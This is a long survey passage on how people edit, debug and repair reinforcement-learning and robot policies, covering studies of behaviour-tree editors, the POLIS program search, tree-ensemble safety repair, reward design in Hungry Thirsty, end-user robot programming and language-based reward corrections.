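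Several people deleted the tree they had been given and started again. They couldn't tell which parts they could reuse, and the long list of saved positions confused them. Of the four who finished both tasks, one improved from 11 minutes to about 3, another improved from 13 minutes to 9, and two became slightly slower. Each person had different tools or a different starting skill level, so the times cannot show which tools were best.

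The deletions matter for learned policies because an algorithm writes those trees, so every editor starts with a tree they did not build and may find it easier to write a new policy than to understand the old one. Starting again is reasonable for a robot arm with a few simple movements, but for a policy that took hours to train, it would mean losing everything the algorithm had learned.

### Adapting one's own plan to a second task

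Paxton, Jonathan and colleagues then ran a larger study, *Evaluating Methods for End-User Creation of Robot Task Plans* (2018), in which people adapted their own plans. They analysed results from 35 students, mostly from technical subjects. They excluded three people because they lacked a technical background, so the results do not represent complete beginners.

Participants had up to 15 minutes for each task. They all used the same tree editor, but the actions available to them depended on their group:

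- The **simple group** taught the arm fixed positions.
- The **motion-planning group** also taught positions, but the robot worked out a path around obstacles.
- The **relative-motion group** taught positions relative to objects that the robot's camera had detected.
- The **SmartMove group** could give more general commands, such as to grasp any block on the right side of the table.

Task A was to move two blocks. For Task B, participants had to adapt their plan to a block in a new position and a closer obstacle.

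| Group | People | Task A success | Task A time | Task B success | Task B time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 9 | 88.9% | 8:39 | 66.7% | 7:06 |
| Motion planning | 9 | 100% | 11:43 | 88.9% | 9:36 |
| Relative motion | 8 | 71.4% | 12:24 | 62.5% | 9:16 |
| SmartMove | 9 | 100% | 10:23 | 100% | 5:40 |

The times are averages in minutes and seconds. The 71.4% matches five people out of seven, so the Task A figure for the relative-motion group probably excludes one person.

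The simple group built a plan fastest, but its success rate fell more when the task changed, from eight people in nine to six. Some participants had taught the arm so many positions that they had to replace many of them after a small change in the scene. One complained that "replacing them one by one every time is a little inconvenient". A SmartMove command could still apply after a block had moved, because it specified which block to pick up instead of a position for the arm.

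The SmartMove group did significantly better in Task B than the motion-planning and relative-motion groups on a score that combined blocks moved, errors and speed. It also did better than the simple group, but that difference was narrowly non-significant under the researchers' stricter threshold for multiple comparisons (p = 0.0207, threshold 0.0167).

All four groups were faster in Task B, but practice could explain part of this. No group built a plan for Task B from scratch, so the study can't show how much time editing saved. It does show that the available actions affect how easily people can adapt a plan. The same should apply to a learned policy. If the warehouse cart's rules contain the front desk's coordinates in ten places, moving the desk requires ten edits, while the rule "drive to the front desk" needs none as long as the cart has the desk's current location.

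After participants left, Paxton and colleagues tested some of their plans in changed scenes, with no further editing. With extra obstacles, SmartMove plans scored an average of 1.65 and motion-planning plans 0.43 (p = 0.029). With the objects in new positions, SmartMove plans scored 2.25 and relative-motion plans 1.5, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.056). Some relative-motion plans worked very well with the new positions and others very badly.

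Participants' usability ratings did not reflect these differences. Group averages ranged from 69.5 to 75.3. The simple group averaged 73.8, close to the SmartMove group's 75.3, although a third of the simple group had failed to adapt their plans to Task B.

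## People's own game programs and the search that improved them

BETR-GUI, the behaviour-tree editor, made suggestions while people were working. POLIS, a system tested in *Can You Improve My Code?* (Abdollahi, Ameen and colleagues, 2023), waited until people had finished and then changed their programs on its own. Twenty-seven people wrote programs that play a simple game, and POLIS searched for better versions of individual lines.

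Participants wrote these policies from scratch, so none of them edited a policy produced by reinforcement learning. The experiment is still informative about debugging, because the improvements found by the search give some idea of how much each participant had missed.

### Writing a program for pay

The participants were mostly computing students at the University of Alberta. Twelve wrote programs for Lunar Lander and 15 for Highway, two games that researchers often use to test reinforcement learning:

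- In **Lunar Lander**, the program fires a spacecraft's engines. It receives eight numbers, such as the craft's height and tilt. A safe landing earns 100 points, a crash costs 100, and smaller rewards and penalties depend on how the craft flies. A score of 200 counts as solving the game.
- In **Highway**, the program drives a car on a three-lane road. It receives the position and speed of its own car and the two nearest cars. It earns points for speed and for staying in the right-hand lane, and a crash ends the drive. The maximum is 50.

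Participants had an hour. They could spend up to ten minutes playing the game themselves, then wrote a program in a small language similar to Python. They could run the program at any time, watch it play with the score and all the input values on screen, and pause to inspect a moment. They earned 15 to 25 Canadian dollars, depending on their final program's score.

They used this feedback a lot. *Program Optimization with Local Search* (Abdollahi, 2022), a thesis on the same study, reports that people tested an average of 28 programs for Lunar Lander and about ten for Highway.

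### One line at a time

POLIS changes a finished program in these steps:

1. Train a neural network to play the game for 2,000 episodes.
2. Run the network for 2,000 steps and record its action in each situation. Keep the 400 situations where the choice matters most, meaning those with the largest gap between the network's estimates for the best and worst actions.
3. Take one line of the person's program and generate possible replacements, shortest first. Leave all the other lines alone. A separate routine fills in any numbers.
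4. Count how often the program with each replacement agrees with the network in the 400 situations, and keep the 20 best candidates.
5. Play the game with those candidates and keep the one with the highest score. If none improves on the existing line, keep the existing line.
6. Move on to the next line, and go back to the top after the last one. Stop when a full pass brings no improvement.
7. Train a new network and repeat the process, five times in all. Keep the best program.

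The measure in step 4 is

$$\text{agreement}(p)=\frac{1}{400}\sum_{s}\mathbf{1}[\,p(s)=\pi(s)\,],$$

where $p(s)$ is the program's action in situation $s$, $\pi(s)$ is the network's action, and the bracket counts 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Agreement is much quicker to calculate than a game score, which requires playing several games. The network therefore works as a filter, while the score decides among the candidates that pass. A replacement that plays well but differently from the network might never get a game.

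Searching line by line keeps the problem small. In Abdollahi's example of a tiny language with three inputs and three operations, finding an expression with seven parts takes more than 82,000 attempts, so this kind of search is unlikely to write a 20-line program from scratch.

The method still requires substantial training. The researchers ran POLIS ten times on each program to see how much the results varied, and trained 50 networks for this. In the thesis, which used a slightly different search for Highway, processing one program took between 17 minutes and almost 14 hours, while the person had spent less than an hour on it.

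### Scores before and after the search

Only one of the 12 Lunar Lander programs had a positive score before the search, and nine had a positive average afterwards. All 15 Highway programs rose to an average above 33. The medians and average numbers of changes in this table are calculated from the published results.

| | Lunar Lander | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Scores before | −449.7 to 52.8 | 5.1 to 35.7 |
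| Median before | −115 | 12.7 |
| Scores after | −124.0 to 252.9 | 33.4 to 40.2 |
| Median after | 67 | 35.4 |
| Line changes per program | 15.2 | 4.8 |

Every program improved, as expected, since POLIS keeps the original line unless it finds one that scores higher. The size of the gain is more informative. Before the search, 11 of the 15 Highway programs crashed in at least 22 of 25 test drives. Afterwards, crashes averaged about three in 25 drives, a large improvement in the game, though that rate would be alarming for a real car.

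A positive score in Lunar Lander can still be far below the 200 points that count as solving the game. One of the nine positive averages was 0.44, and only one program passed 200. Abdollahi and colleagues do not say whether the final test games were separate from those POLIS used to choose between lines. If the two sets overlapped, the scores after the search are somewhat too high.

The scores reported from before the search understate how well participants' best programs did. Abdollahi explains that POLIS processed every working program a person had tested, and the results include only the one that scored highest after the search, along with its original score. A person may have written a better program that improved less. In the thesis, the median Highway score before the search was 11.2, but the median of participants' best scores was 25.1. In Lunar Lander, three participants had written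 at least one program with a positive score, compared with one in the reported scores.

Many authors also failed to recognise their best program. Nine of the 15 Highway authors and four of the 12 Lunar Lander authors submitted a program that scored lower than one they had already tested. One Highway author submitted a program that averaged 12.44 instead of one that averaged 35.71, which reduced their pay by about $4.65. These averages come from 25 drives, but the author may have watched only one or two, so a lucky drive could easily have misled them.

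### A condition that could never be true

Abdollahi and colleagues print a Highway program before and after the search. Its author wanted the car to slow down in some situations, so the program first tests whether another car is in the same lane and whether its position across the road differs from the player's by more than 200.

Two cars in the same lane have the same position across the road, so the difference is zero. The condition is never true, and the car never slows down. The author may have meant the distance along the road, which is a different input.

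The table describes the two versions in words.

| | Author's program | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| When the car slows down | Never, because the condition is impossible | While it is changing lanes |
| If another car is in the same lane | Usually moves left | Moves right, or left if it is already in the right-hand lane and the nearest car is in that lane |
| Otherwise | Speeds up | Keeps its current speed |
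| Average score over 25 drives | 6.8 | 39.0 |

POLIS changed five lines. It replaced the impossible condition with a test of whether the car is moving sideways, so the instruction to slow down now has an effect. But the car still does not slow down because of another car, which the author seems to have wanted. POLIS also removed the only instruction to speed up.

The scoring rules help explain the new strategy. Driving in the right-hand lane earns more points than driving fast, and a car can't earn any more points after a crash. A car that drives cautiously can therefore score well without ever accelerating. The program's author might have been happy with this, since pay depended on the score, but someone who wanted a car that overtakes would not have been.

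The researchers do not report the score after each change, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from fixing the impossible condition. Stopping the car from accelerating might alone have prevented many of the crashes. Both versions also ignore distance along the road, so the car may change lanes to avoid another car that is far away or behind it.

### What the authors missed and what they supplied

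This author could watch the car and see every input value, yet the fault remained. The car was failing to slow down, which is harder to notice on screen than a wrong action because a car that never slows down looks much like one that has had no reason to. An editor that marked lines that never ran during a drive would have helped.

Abdollahi and colleagues argue that people supplied a good overall structure but got the details wrong. The best Lunar Lander result supports this. It came from the longest program, which had 52 lines and scored −21.5 before the search and 252.9 after it. The search could not have written a program that long by itself.

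In Highway, the structure people gave their programs may have mattered less. For nine of the 15 programs, the worst of the ten runs had the same average score, 34.64. For six programs, the best run scored 35.84. Such different programs probably reached identical scores because many of them ended up driving in the same way. The search may have found a simple strategy that almost any program with a few conditions can express. The program that reached the highest score, 40.2, had started at 31.95, so a good structure may still have helped it go beyond that strategy.

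The researchers could have helped to settle the question by distilling the same neural networks directly into trees, as Bastani and colleagues did, and comparing the trees' scores with those of the improved programs. They also do not report how well the networks themselves played. The experiment does show that a person, a search and a neural network together do better than the person alone within an hour, although the best unaided Highway program, at 35.71, beat the average result of the search for nine of the 15 authors.

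### Two faults at once

POLIS barely improved two Lunar Lander programs. Both scored −125.12 at the start, and the people who wrote them stopped writing within seven minutes. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that POLIS gets stuck when a program needs changes to several lines at once, because each change has to raise the score by itself.

A small program from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, used in a separate test, shows how this happens. The program should turn a list of numbers into running totals, so that [4, 3, 6] becomes [4, 7, 13]. Its two faults are that it stops one item too early and adds the next number instead of the previous total. If the list of totals starts as all zeros, the program produces [7, 9, 0].

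Correcting only the addition gives [4, 7, 0], which is still wrong. If the score counts only fully correct answers, this change does not improve it, so POLIS rejects the change. The researchers therefore changed the score to measure how far each number is from the right one. The error then falls from 18 to 13 after the first correction and to 0 after the second, and POLIS found both corrections.

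The behaviour tree with the red cube had a similar problem, because clearing the blue cube was useless until the robot could also put the red one down. A person can plan the two changes together, but a search that accepts only immediate improvements needs a score that rewards each step.

### Nobody asked the authors about the new code

Abdollahi and colleagues say that people would probably understand the improved versions of programs they wrote, because these versions keep most of the original structure. They did not test this, and participants never saw the changes POLIS made to their programs. Abdollahi leaves the test to future work.

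The claim is more plausible for Highway than for Lunar Lander. The Lunar Lander programs averaged 15.2 changes, and four of them had more changes than lines, presumably because POLIS changed some lines repeatedly. Even the short Highway example tests whether the car's position is below 7.9317, and a reader has to know that the right-hand lane is at position 8 to understand it. The researchers also removed conditions that had no effect before discussing this program.

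*Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024) describes a later method in which a language model, rather than a person, writes the starting programs. A search then improves them, beginning with the highest-scoring one. The search budget starts small and grows if the search doesn't find a perfect program. People who receive the result wrote none of it, so they can't rely on remembering its original structure.

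### Fixing unsafe decisions automatically

POLIS searches the whole program for changes that raise its score. Other automatic editors start from a specific fault and try to change as little as possible. Cascioli, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, define a fault as a decision that can take the agent from a situation where it could still guarantee safety to one where it no longer can. If a car enters a bend too fast and crashes several steps later, the fault is the decision to enter at that speed.

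Their policies consist of about 20 small decision trees. Each tree gives every action a value, and the policy adds up the values and chooses the action with the highest total. The repair goes through a loop:

1. Run the policy many times, steering chance events towards bad outcomes, and collect the runs that end in failure.
2. Find the faulty decisions in those runs.
3. Change the values at the trees' leaves just enough that the policy no longer makes any of those decisions.
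4. Repeat until no new faults turn up, then try to prove that the policy is safe.

In symbols, step 3 finds new leaf values $v'$ that are as close as possible to the old values $v$:

$$\min_{v'}\sum |v'-v| \quad\text{so that}\quad V'(s,a) < \max_{b\neq a} V'(s,b)$$

for every fault, where $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the faulty action, and $V'$ is the new total for an action. Suppose "drive on" has a total of 1.1 and "brake" has 0.7. Raising one leaf's value for braking by 0.41 is enough to make the policy brake. The same leaf also affects other situations, which may contain similar faults or may have been fine before.

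The researchers tested the repaired policies from up to 10,000 starting situations, which in most tasks were different from those used for the repair. In one delivery task, the share of unsafe starting situations fell from 100% to 1.2%, and the share of runs that reached the goal rose from 0% to 98.8%. The researchers proved six of the repaired policies safe.

The exceptions show why someone should still review the result. The table gives the outcomes for two versions of a block-stacking task. For each fault, the narrow repair, which the researchers used as a comparison, adds a small tree that changes the decision only in that exact situation.

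| | Unsafe starting situations | Runs that reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Version with 1 fault:** original | 1.1% | 92.0% |
| Changed leaf values | 0% | 77.7% |
| Narrow repair | 0% | 92.8% |
| **Version with 15 faults:** original | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Changed leaf values | 0% | 37.3% |
| Narrow repair | 0.9% | 92.7% |

With 15 faults, the smallest change to the numbers changed the robot's behaviour greatly. The robot was safe but often went in circles without finishing. With one fault, the narrow repair was just as safe and didn't cause this problem. However, both block-stacking tests reused the starting situations from the repair. In most other tasks, the narrow repair left far more unsafe situations than changing the leaf values did.

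No people took part in these experiments. A reviewer would have trouble judging the repair from the altered numbers, because each decision depends on a sum across 20 trees. They could more easily compare how the old and new policies behave and decide whether the extra safety is worth the unfinished tasks.

### Patching or retraining after a failed safety check

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, argue for small repairs because retraining changes a policy everywhere and may introduce new failures. Their method divides the possible situations into cells and changes the action only in selected cells. A different action in one cell can still lead the agent into situations it rarely met before.

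Retraining can also target known failures. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) trace a failed safety check back to earlier situations from which the policy goes wrong. They train the decision tree further, with half of the episodes starting from those situations, and accept the new tree only if it passes a check against the old one. In a task where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, this produced a provably successful policy in 53 of 60 runs. Some of those runs began with two versions of the same tree, so the 60 runs are not all independent.

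Their pole-balancing results show that people reviewing edits can't treat a high return as a substitute for a safety check. One policy with a nearly perfect return was proved safe for only 27 of the required 200 steps, although the proof method is cautious and can reject a safe policy.

An automatic editor should not be able to change the test used to evaluate it. In *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads* (2026), an agent edits a table of target actions by shifting blocks of entries up or down. It cannot change the simulator, the reward or the evaluation, and it is never shown results from the 5,000 held-out episodes used to check its work.

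### Pruning with a record of every change

Editing can also make a policy easier to read. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) use Kohler and colleagues' method to distil neural networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves, then prune them. This pruning can change what the policy does, unlike the pruning in Overcooked, which never changed the partner's behaviour.

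Their most successful algorithm runs the policy, counts how often it uses each part of the tree, and removes a batch of the least-used parts. It then runs the smaller tree. If the return has dropped too far, it rejects the change and tries each half of the batch separately. It saves every accepted change with the new return, so a person can follow how the tree shrank.

The lowest acceptable return at each step is

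$$R_{\min}=\min\big(\max(R_{\text{last}}-\Delta,\ \Phi),\ \Gamma\big),$$

where $R_{\text{last}}$ is the return after the previous accepted change, $\Delta$ is the largest loss allowed in one step, and $\Phi$ is a floor for the whole process. The last term, $\Gamma$, is the original return minus $\Delta$, and it stops one lucky result from setting too high a standard. Suppose the original return is 200, $\Delta$ is 10 and $\Phi$ is 160. A tree that has already fallen to 185 can go down to 175 at the next step. Several small losses can therefore add up to 40 points, although each of them looks acceptable in the record.

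In a version of Lunar Lander, the tree shrank from 1,024 leaves to 32 while its average return fell from 236.5 to 206.4, still above the 200 needed to solve the game. But the standard deviation was about 91 points even for the 32-leaf tree. Removing one more leaf lowered the average to 168.2, and removing another raised it to 182.1. Differences like these could be due to chance, so a reviewer can see from the record exactly what changed, but can't always tell whether the change affected performance.

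Ringer and Tokic use the number of leaves as a proxy for readability and say that user studies are still necessary. A reviewer would also need to check which rules were removed. The algorithm first removes rules that the policy seldom uses, and it relies only on the return to avoid removing important ones. If the warehouse cart rarely met people during the test runs, and the reward included no penalty for passing too close to them, pruning could remove the rule that makes the cart stop.

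## Changing rewards or giving corrections instead of editing

If pruning removed the warehouse cart's safety rule, someone could write the rule back in, change the reward, or correct the cart's behaviour. Whether editing is better than the other two depends partly on how well people do with them.

### One reward, worked through

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied reward design in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps, the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty and having to go back to the water. The aim is to spend as few steps hungry as possible.

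In the best policy, a thirsty agent goes to the water and drinks, and otherwise it goes to the food and eats. If the actions were whole tasks, as in Overcooked, a tree would need only one test. Booth and colleagues instead asked people to choose a reward made up of four numbers. One participant chose these:

| Reward per step | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

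The participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and being both is worst. But the policy with the highest return under the resulting reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the smaller of the two grids in the study, and the agent makes a fairly lucky trip:

- It walks to the food without becoming thirsty and earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7.
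- It eats for ten steps, the average time until thirst returns, and earns 10 × 1 = 10.
- It walks back hungry and thirsty and loses 9 × 1 = 9.

The trip takes 28 steps and earns 3.7. If constant drinking keeps thirst away, staying at the water for 28 steps earns 8.4. Most trips would also earn less than this one, because the agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty before it reaches the food.

An obvious repair, lowering the 0.3 to 0 so that the agent earns nothing by staying at the water, doesn't make the trips worthwhile. The average trip then earns a negative total reward, because the agent still loses a point for every thirsty step on the way back. Raising the −1 to 0 does make the trips worthwhile, even though that number applies only when the agent is hungry and thirsty, and the fault is that the agent stays at the water when it isn't thirsty.

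Changing a reward is therefore an indirect way to change behaviour. The designer sets the reward for one kind of situation, and the learning algorithm recalculates the best action in every situation. In a larger task nobody could do this calculation by hand, so designers find out what a new reward does by training an agent and watching it. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that even a small correction to a reward can backfire, since the algorithm searches for whatever scores highest and can exploit any remaining error.

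### Thirty experts and four numbers

The participant who chose those numbers was one of 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students. The participants had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings. They had to train at least three agents, and the ten best results earned a $10 bonus.

A plain reward of 1 for every step without hunger would have worked with any of the available algorithms. But 97% of participants added something to it, usually to guide the agent towards the water or punish it for being hungry. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

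To judge the final rewards, Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each one and checked whether it avoided hunger as effectively as the best policy for the plain reward, across all 12 placements of the food and water. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, and 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of the experts submitted a reward that would have led even a perfect learning algorithm to the wrong behaviour in some layouts.

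Some participants may never have seen their reward fail. The food and water moved each time someone trained a new agent, and a third of the layouts put them in opposite corners. If every layout was equally likely, a person who trained three agents had about a 30% chance of never getting one of these harder layouts.

The participants' comments suggest a more basic cause. While they worked, 83% talked about how good or bad each situation was. One, for example, rated being hungry and thirsty as the worst. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, so that a small reward the agent can collect at every step may be worth more than a large one it has to walk to.

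### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues also tested whether participants had overfit their rewards, meaning tuned them too closely to one algorithm. They trained new agents on every reward each participant had tried, using three common algorithms at standard settings. They counted a participant's final reward as overfit if one of that participant's earlier rewards clearly beat it with at least one of the three algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfit by this measure.

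In one case, agents trained with one of the algorithms averaged about 28 steps without hunger per episode under a participant's earlier reward, but only 0.2 under the same participant's final reward. These averages cover all of training, including the agents' early mistakes.

The 68% may overstate the problem, though. A "clear" win meant 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes, or only four per episode. Any earlier reward could win with any of the three algorithms, so each participant had several chances to fail. The test also left out the participant's own algorithm and settings, so it can't distinguish a reward that suited those settings especially well from one that was a poor choice.

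A separate experiment without participants gives firmer evidence. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 reward functions with one algorithm, changing only how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. The rankings of the reward functions under two settings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Agents trained on one reward function spent 2 to 10 steps per episode without hunger under the first setting and 43 to 51 under the second.

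Someone who repairs a reward may therefore have to repair it again when the team changes its algorithm. A hand edit to a tree does not depend on the algorithm in this way, although retraining the tree can undo the edit.

### Tuning a reward without training

Training time also makes reward design hard to study. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a game also used in the POLIS experiment. They left training out of the sessions because it would have taken too long.

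Participants watched 15 pairs of video clips, and in each pair they could see which landing an expert preferred. Their job was to find weights that gave the preferred landing the higher return. Five people saw only the returns for each pair. The other six also saw a score for how well their reward agreed with the expert. If there are no ties, the score is

$$\frac{P-Q}{P+Q},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs on which the reward and the expert agree and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. A reward that agrees on 12 pairs out of 15 scores 0.6.

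After the sessions, the researchers trained agents on everyone's final rewards. The agents landed on the target pad in 63% of attempts with the agreement score and 20% without it (p = 0.042). Given the small group and the published standard error, the 20% almost certainly comes from one person's reward working nearly every time and the other four hardly ever working.

Participants changed the weights about 44 times with the score and 50 times without it. The score also requires someone to compare the clips first, which one of the researchers did in this study. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) had already tested the score on an easier task, in which 11 practitioners chose between ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. With the score, they were 41% more successful at choosing a reward that produced a good policy.

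### The same rewards with a different algorithm

In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025), twelve graduate students wrote rewards for a simulated robot arm that has to open a cabinet. After writing a reward, they trained a policy with it, watched videos of the policy and revised the reward.

The researchers then trained new policies on the final rewards with PPO, a standard algorithm. The average score, leaving out the best and worst quarters of the runs, was 0.44, where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the performance reached with the task's own reward, which specialists had tuned heavily. Two of the 12 rewards had sign errors that gave the arm points for moving away from the cabinet, although the people who wrote them had been able to watch videos of the arm.

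With the researchers' own algorithm, HEPO, the same 12 rewards averaged 0.94. HEPO trains two policies together. One follows only the person's reward, while the other solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)+H(\pi)\quad\text{so that}\quad J(\pi)\ge J(\pi_H).$$

Here $J$ measures whether the cabinet ends up open, $H$ is the return under the person's reward, and $\pi_H$ is the policy trained only on that reward. HEPO gives more weight to $J$ when $\pi$ does worse than $\pi_H$ at opening the cabinet, and less when it does better.

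PPO had less information in this comparison because it had no access to $J$. But two other methods that used $J$ scored 0.00, so access to $J$ was not enough by itself. HEPO can help only when someone can already measure success exactly, for example by checking whether a cabinet is open. For the study of policy editing, the result means that people's rewards can look much worse or much better depending on the algorithm that learns from them.

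### Goals and rules for a household robot

The people in these studies knew reinforcement learning, and most users of a household robot do not. Ayalew, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, recruited 409 people online, of whom about a third had any programming experience. Participants programmed a simulated robot in a house with four rooms by dragging blocks together on a screen. Each person did three of ten tasks, such as delivering coffee or moving toys, in one of four ways:

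- The **steps group** listed actions in order, with loops and conditions.
- The **rules group** wrote if-then rules, such as what to do when a person enters the room.
- The **goals group** stated only the outcomes they wanted and gave each one a high, medium or low priority. The software turned these into rewards of 5, 3 or 1 and computed a policy.
- The **full-problem group** stated goals too, but also had to list the actions and the features of the house that the algorithm should consider.

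The researchers ran each program from five random starts, or for 1,200 steps if the task had no end, and counted it as correct only if it worked every time.

| Group | Correct programs | Average time | Average number of blocks | Usability (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 72% | 4.8 minutes | 6.2 | 67.9 |
| Rules | 68% | 4.3 minutes | 10.2 | 68.9 |
| Goals | 60% | 5.3 minutes | 2.8 | 61.6 |
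| Full problem | 51% | 5.3 minutes | 8.7 | 54.5 |

The full-problem group was significantly less successful than each of the others. The goals group was significantly less successful than the steps group but did not differ significantly from the rules group. The times did not differ significantly either.

Participants wrote every program from scratch, so the study does not test editing. It does compare people who stated goals for a learning algorithm with people who wrote rules for the same tasks. Stating goals gave no overall advantage, even though participants avoided the usual wait for training. The house was small enough that the software typically computed a policy from a set of goals in about a twentieth of a second, and participants could watch a simulation of the result. Still, 40% of the goals group's programs were wrong, while the group's average confidence that they had done the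 task correctly was 4.05 out of 5.

### Typical mistakes with each method

In the steps group, most mistakes involved loops, for example in a task where the robot had to keep avoiding a person. In the rules group, 32.5% of those who made a mistake had written rules that conflicted, and 30% had left out a rule they needed. Conflicting rules were hard to debug because the robot did not always behave the same way. An ordinary decision tree avoids this problem because each situation leads to only one leaf.

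In the goals group, 34% of those who made a mistake had listed every step as a goal. For the coffee task, that could mean separate goals for being in the kitchen, holding the coffee and reaching the person. The robot might then earn enough reward by staying in the kitchen that it has no reason to leave, much like the agent that never left the water. The novices and many of the experts seem to have rewarded a useful intermediate step without considering that the agent might collect that reward repeatedly.

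Another 20% stated a goal that made sense for a person but not for the robot, which could sense only the room it was in and had no memory. After carrying the last toy out of the kitchen, the robot had to go back to confirm that the kitchen was empty, so a correct goal presumably had to include being in the kitchen. In the full-problem group, almost half of those who made a mistake left out actions or features that the robot needed.

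Ayalew and colleagues say the lack of a debugging tool was a problem for the people who stated goals. They suggest letting users add a reward and watch the robot's plan change immediately.

### When a goal is easier to state than the rules

Stating goals worked relatively well when the robot had to deal with many possibilities. In one task, the robot had to find a toy that could start in any room and take it to the playroom. The goals group did significantly better on this task than the rules group. People writing rules have to cover each room and what to do if the toy isn't there, whereas the algorithm can work out the search from a stated goal.

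Ayalew and colleagues say that the goals group also beat the steps group on such tasks, but they report a significant difference only from the rules group. They also conclude that uncertainty about where the robot must end up hurts people who state goals less than people who use the other methods. For both conclusions, they used the same comparison task, in which the robot moves either coffee or mail from the porch to the kitchen. The goals group did badly on that task, so something peculiar to it could make stating goals look good in both cases.

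Beyond this study, there are general reasons to use rewards. "The cabinet is open" is a short and exact goal, but nobody could write a short list of rules for every joint of a robot arm that would open it from any starting position. A reward can also lead to a strategy that its designer would never have thought of, while an editor can improve a policy only in ways they can put into rules.

Editing is likely to be most useful when a person knows exactly what the agent should do in a situation they can describe. For example, the rule for the thirsty agent can be written in one line, but more than half of the experts failed to find four reward values that reliably produced that behavior.

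### Typed corrections to a reward

A person can also change a reward without writing it. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people typed corrections such as "Don't spill on my laptop" to a simulated robot arm. The system, called FLEX, scores each possible path $\tau$ of the arm with

$$R(\tau)=\theta_1\phi_1(\tau)+\theta_2\phi_2(\tau)+\dots,$$

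where each feature $\phi$ measures something about the path, such as its distance from the laptop, and each weight $\theta$ sets how much that feature matters. A language model uses the correction to change the list of features. It can add a feature, widen one (from the laptop to all electronic devices) or remove one. The system then learns the weights from demonstrations, and the robot plans a new path.

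Twelve people, five with little or no experience of robots, tried FLEX and two other systems, ALGAE and MFE. ALGAE can only add features, while MFE starts with a long list of features and removes the irrelevant ones. Participants gave each system five successive corrections as the objects on the table changed. They could see the intended path beside the robot's current one, so they did not have to decide how the robot should behave.

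After the five corrections, participants rated the system on a scale from 1 to 7. Three of the statements were about unwanted changes:

- The robot had wrongly changed its understanding of things the person did not want to change.
- It still did the other parts of the task correctly after a correction.
- It had changed parts of the task that were already right.

Overall, people rated FLEX significantly better than ALGAE on these statements (p = 0.047), but its lead over MFE was not significant (p = 0.074). They also thought FLEX understood what they wanted better than the other two systems did, but did not find it significantly easier to use.

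The questions address side effects directly, which the Overcooked study did not do. But participants could judge only what they saw, which can be misleading, as the researchers' example shows. A robot carrying coffee has learned to avoid a laptop, and a phone is lying next to the laptop. The robot stays away from both, so the person is satisfied, although the robot's reward does not account for the phone. The fault appears only when someone removes the laptop. To find it earlier, a person would have to read the list of features or test the robot with the phone alone.

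The comparison also favoured FLEX because the researchers designed the series of scenes so the robot would need all three kinds of change. In a separate test on a simple grid, adding a feature went wrong in 8.6% of 105 trials, widening one in 5.7% and removing one in 3.8%. If these errors are independent, about one correction in six contains at least one.

FLEX also cannot express some corrections. If a person asks the robot to stay even further from the laptop, FLEX does not use the words "even further", because the weights come only from the demonstrations. By contrast, an editor could change the number in the cart's two-metre rule.

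### No direct comparison with editing

None of these experiments asked some people to edit a policy and others to change a reward to repair the same fault. Ayalew and colleagues come closest, but their participants wrote new programs. The FLEX study compared three ways of changing a reward. The five-minute retraining in Overcooked left the reward unchanged.

Hungry Thirsty would be convenient for this comparison. Researchers could show participants the agent that never leaves the water, then ask half to change its four reward numbers and the other half to change its rules.

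## Finding the fault and judging the change

An editor may change a rule easily without improving the policy, because they repaired the wrong fault or accepted a harmful change. *Compiled Agency* (2026) describes a wrong diagnosis, although the editor was an AI coding agent revising a program that plays Civilization. Five new settlers each died a turn after the program built them. The coding agent blamed enemy attacks and twice added escorts, but both repairs failed because the problem was a lack of food. The agent then changed the program to build settlers only when there was spare food, and a new settler survived in a replay of the same game.

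Two experiments with people cover the steps before and after an edit. One tested a procedure for finding an agent's faults, and the other tested how well people judge whether an updated agent is better. Participants did not edit any rules in either experiment.

### A debriefing for a losing agent

The US Army developed the after-action review to help soldiers learn from training exercises. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested a version for assessing AI agents, called After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI). It has seven steps, and steps 3 to 6 repeat for each decision under review:

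1. A facilitator explains the domain, such as the rules of a game.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. The facilitator goes over what was supposed to happen.
4. The person assessing the agent describes what did happen.
5. They explain why it happened.
6. They record what they have learned from the decision.
7. At the end, they record what they have learned from all the decisions together.

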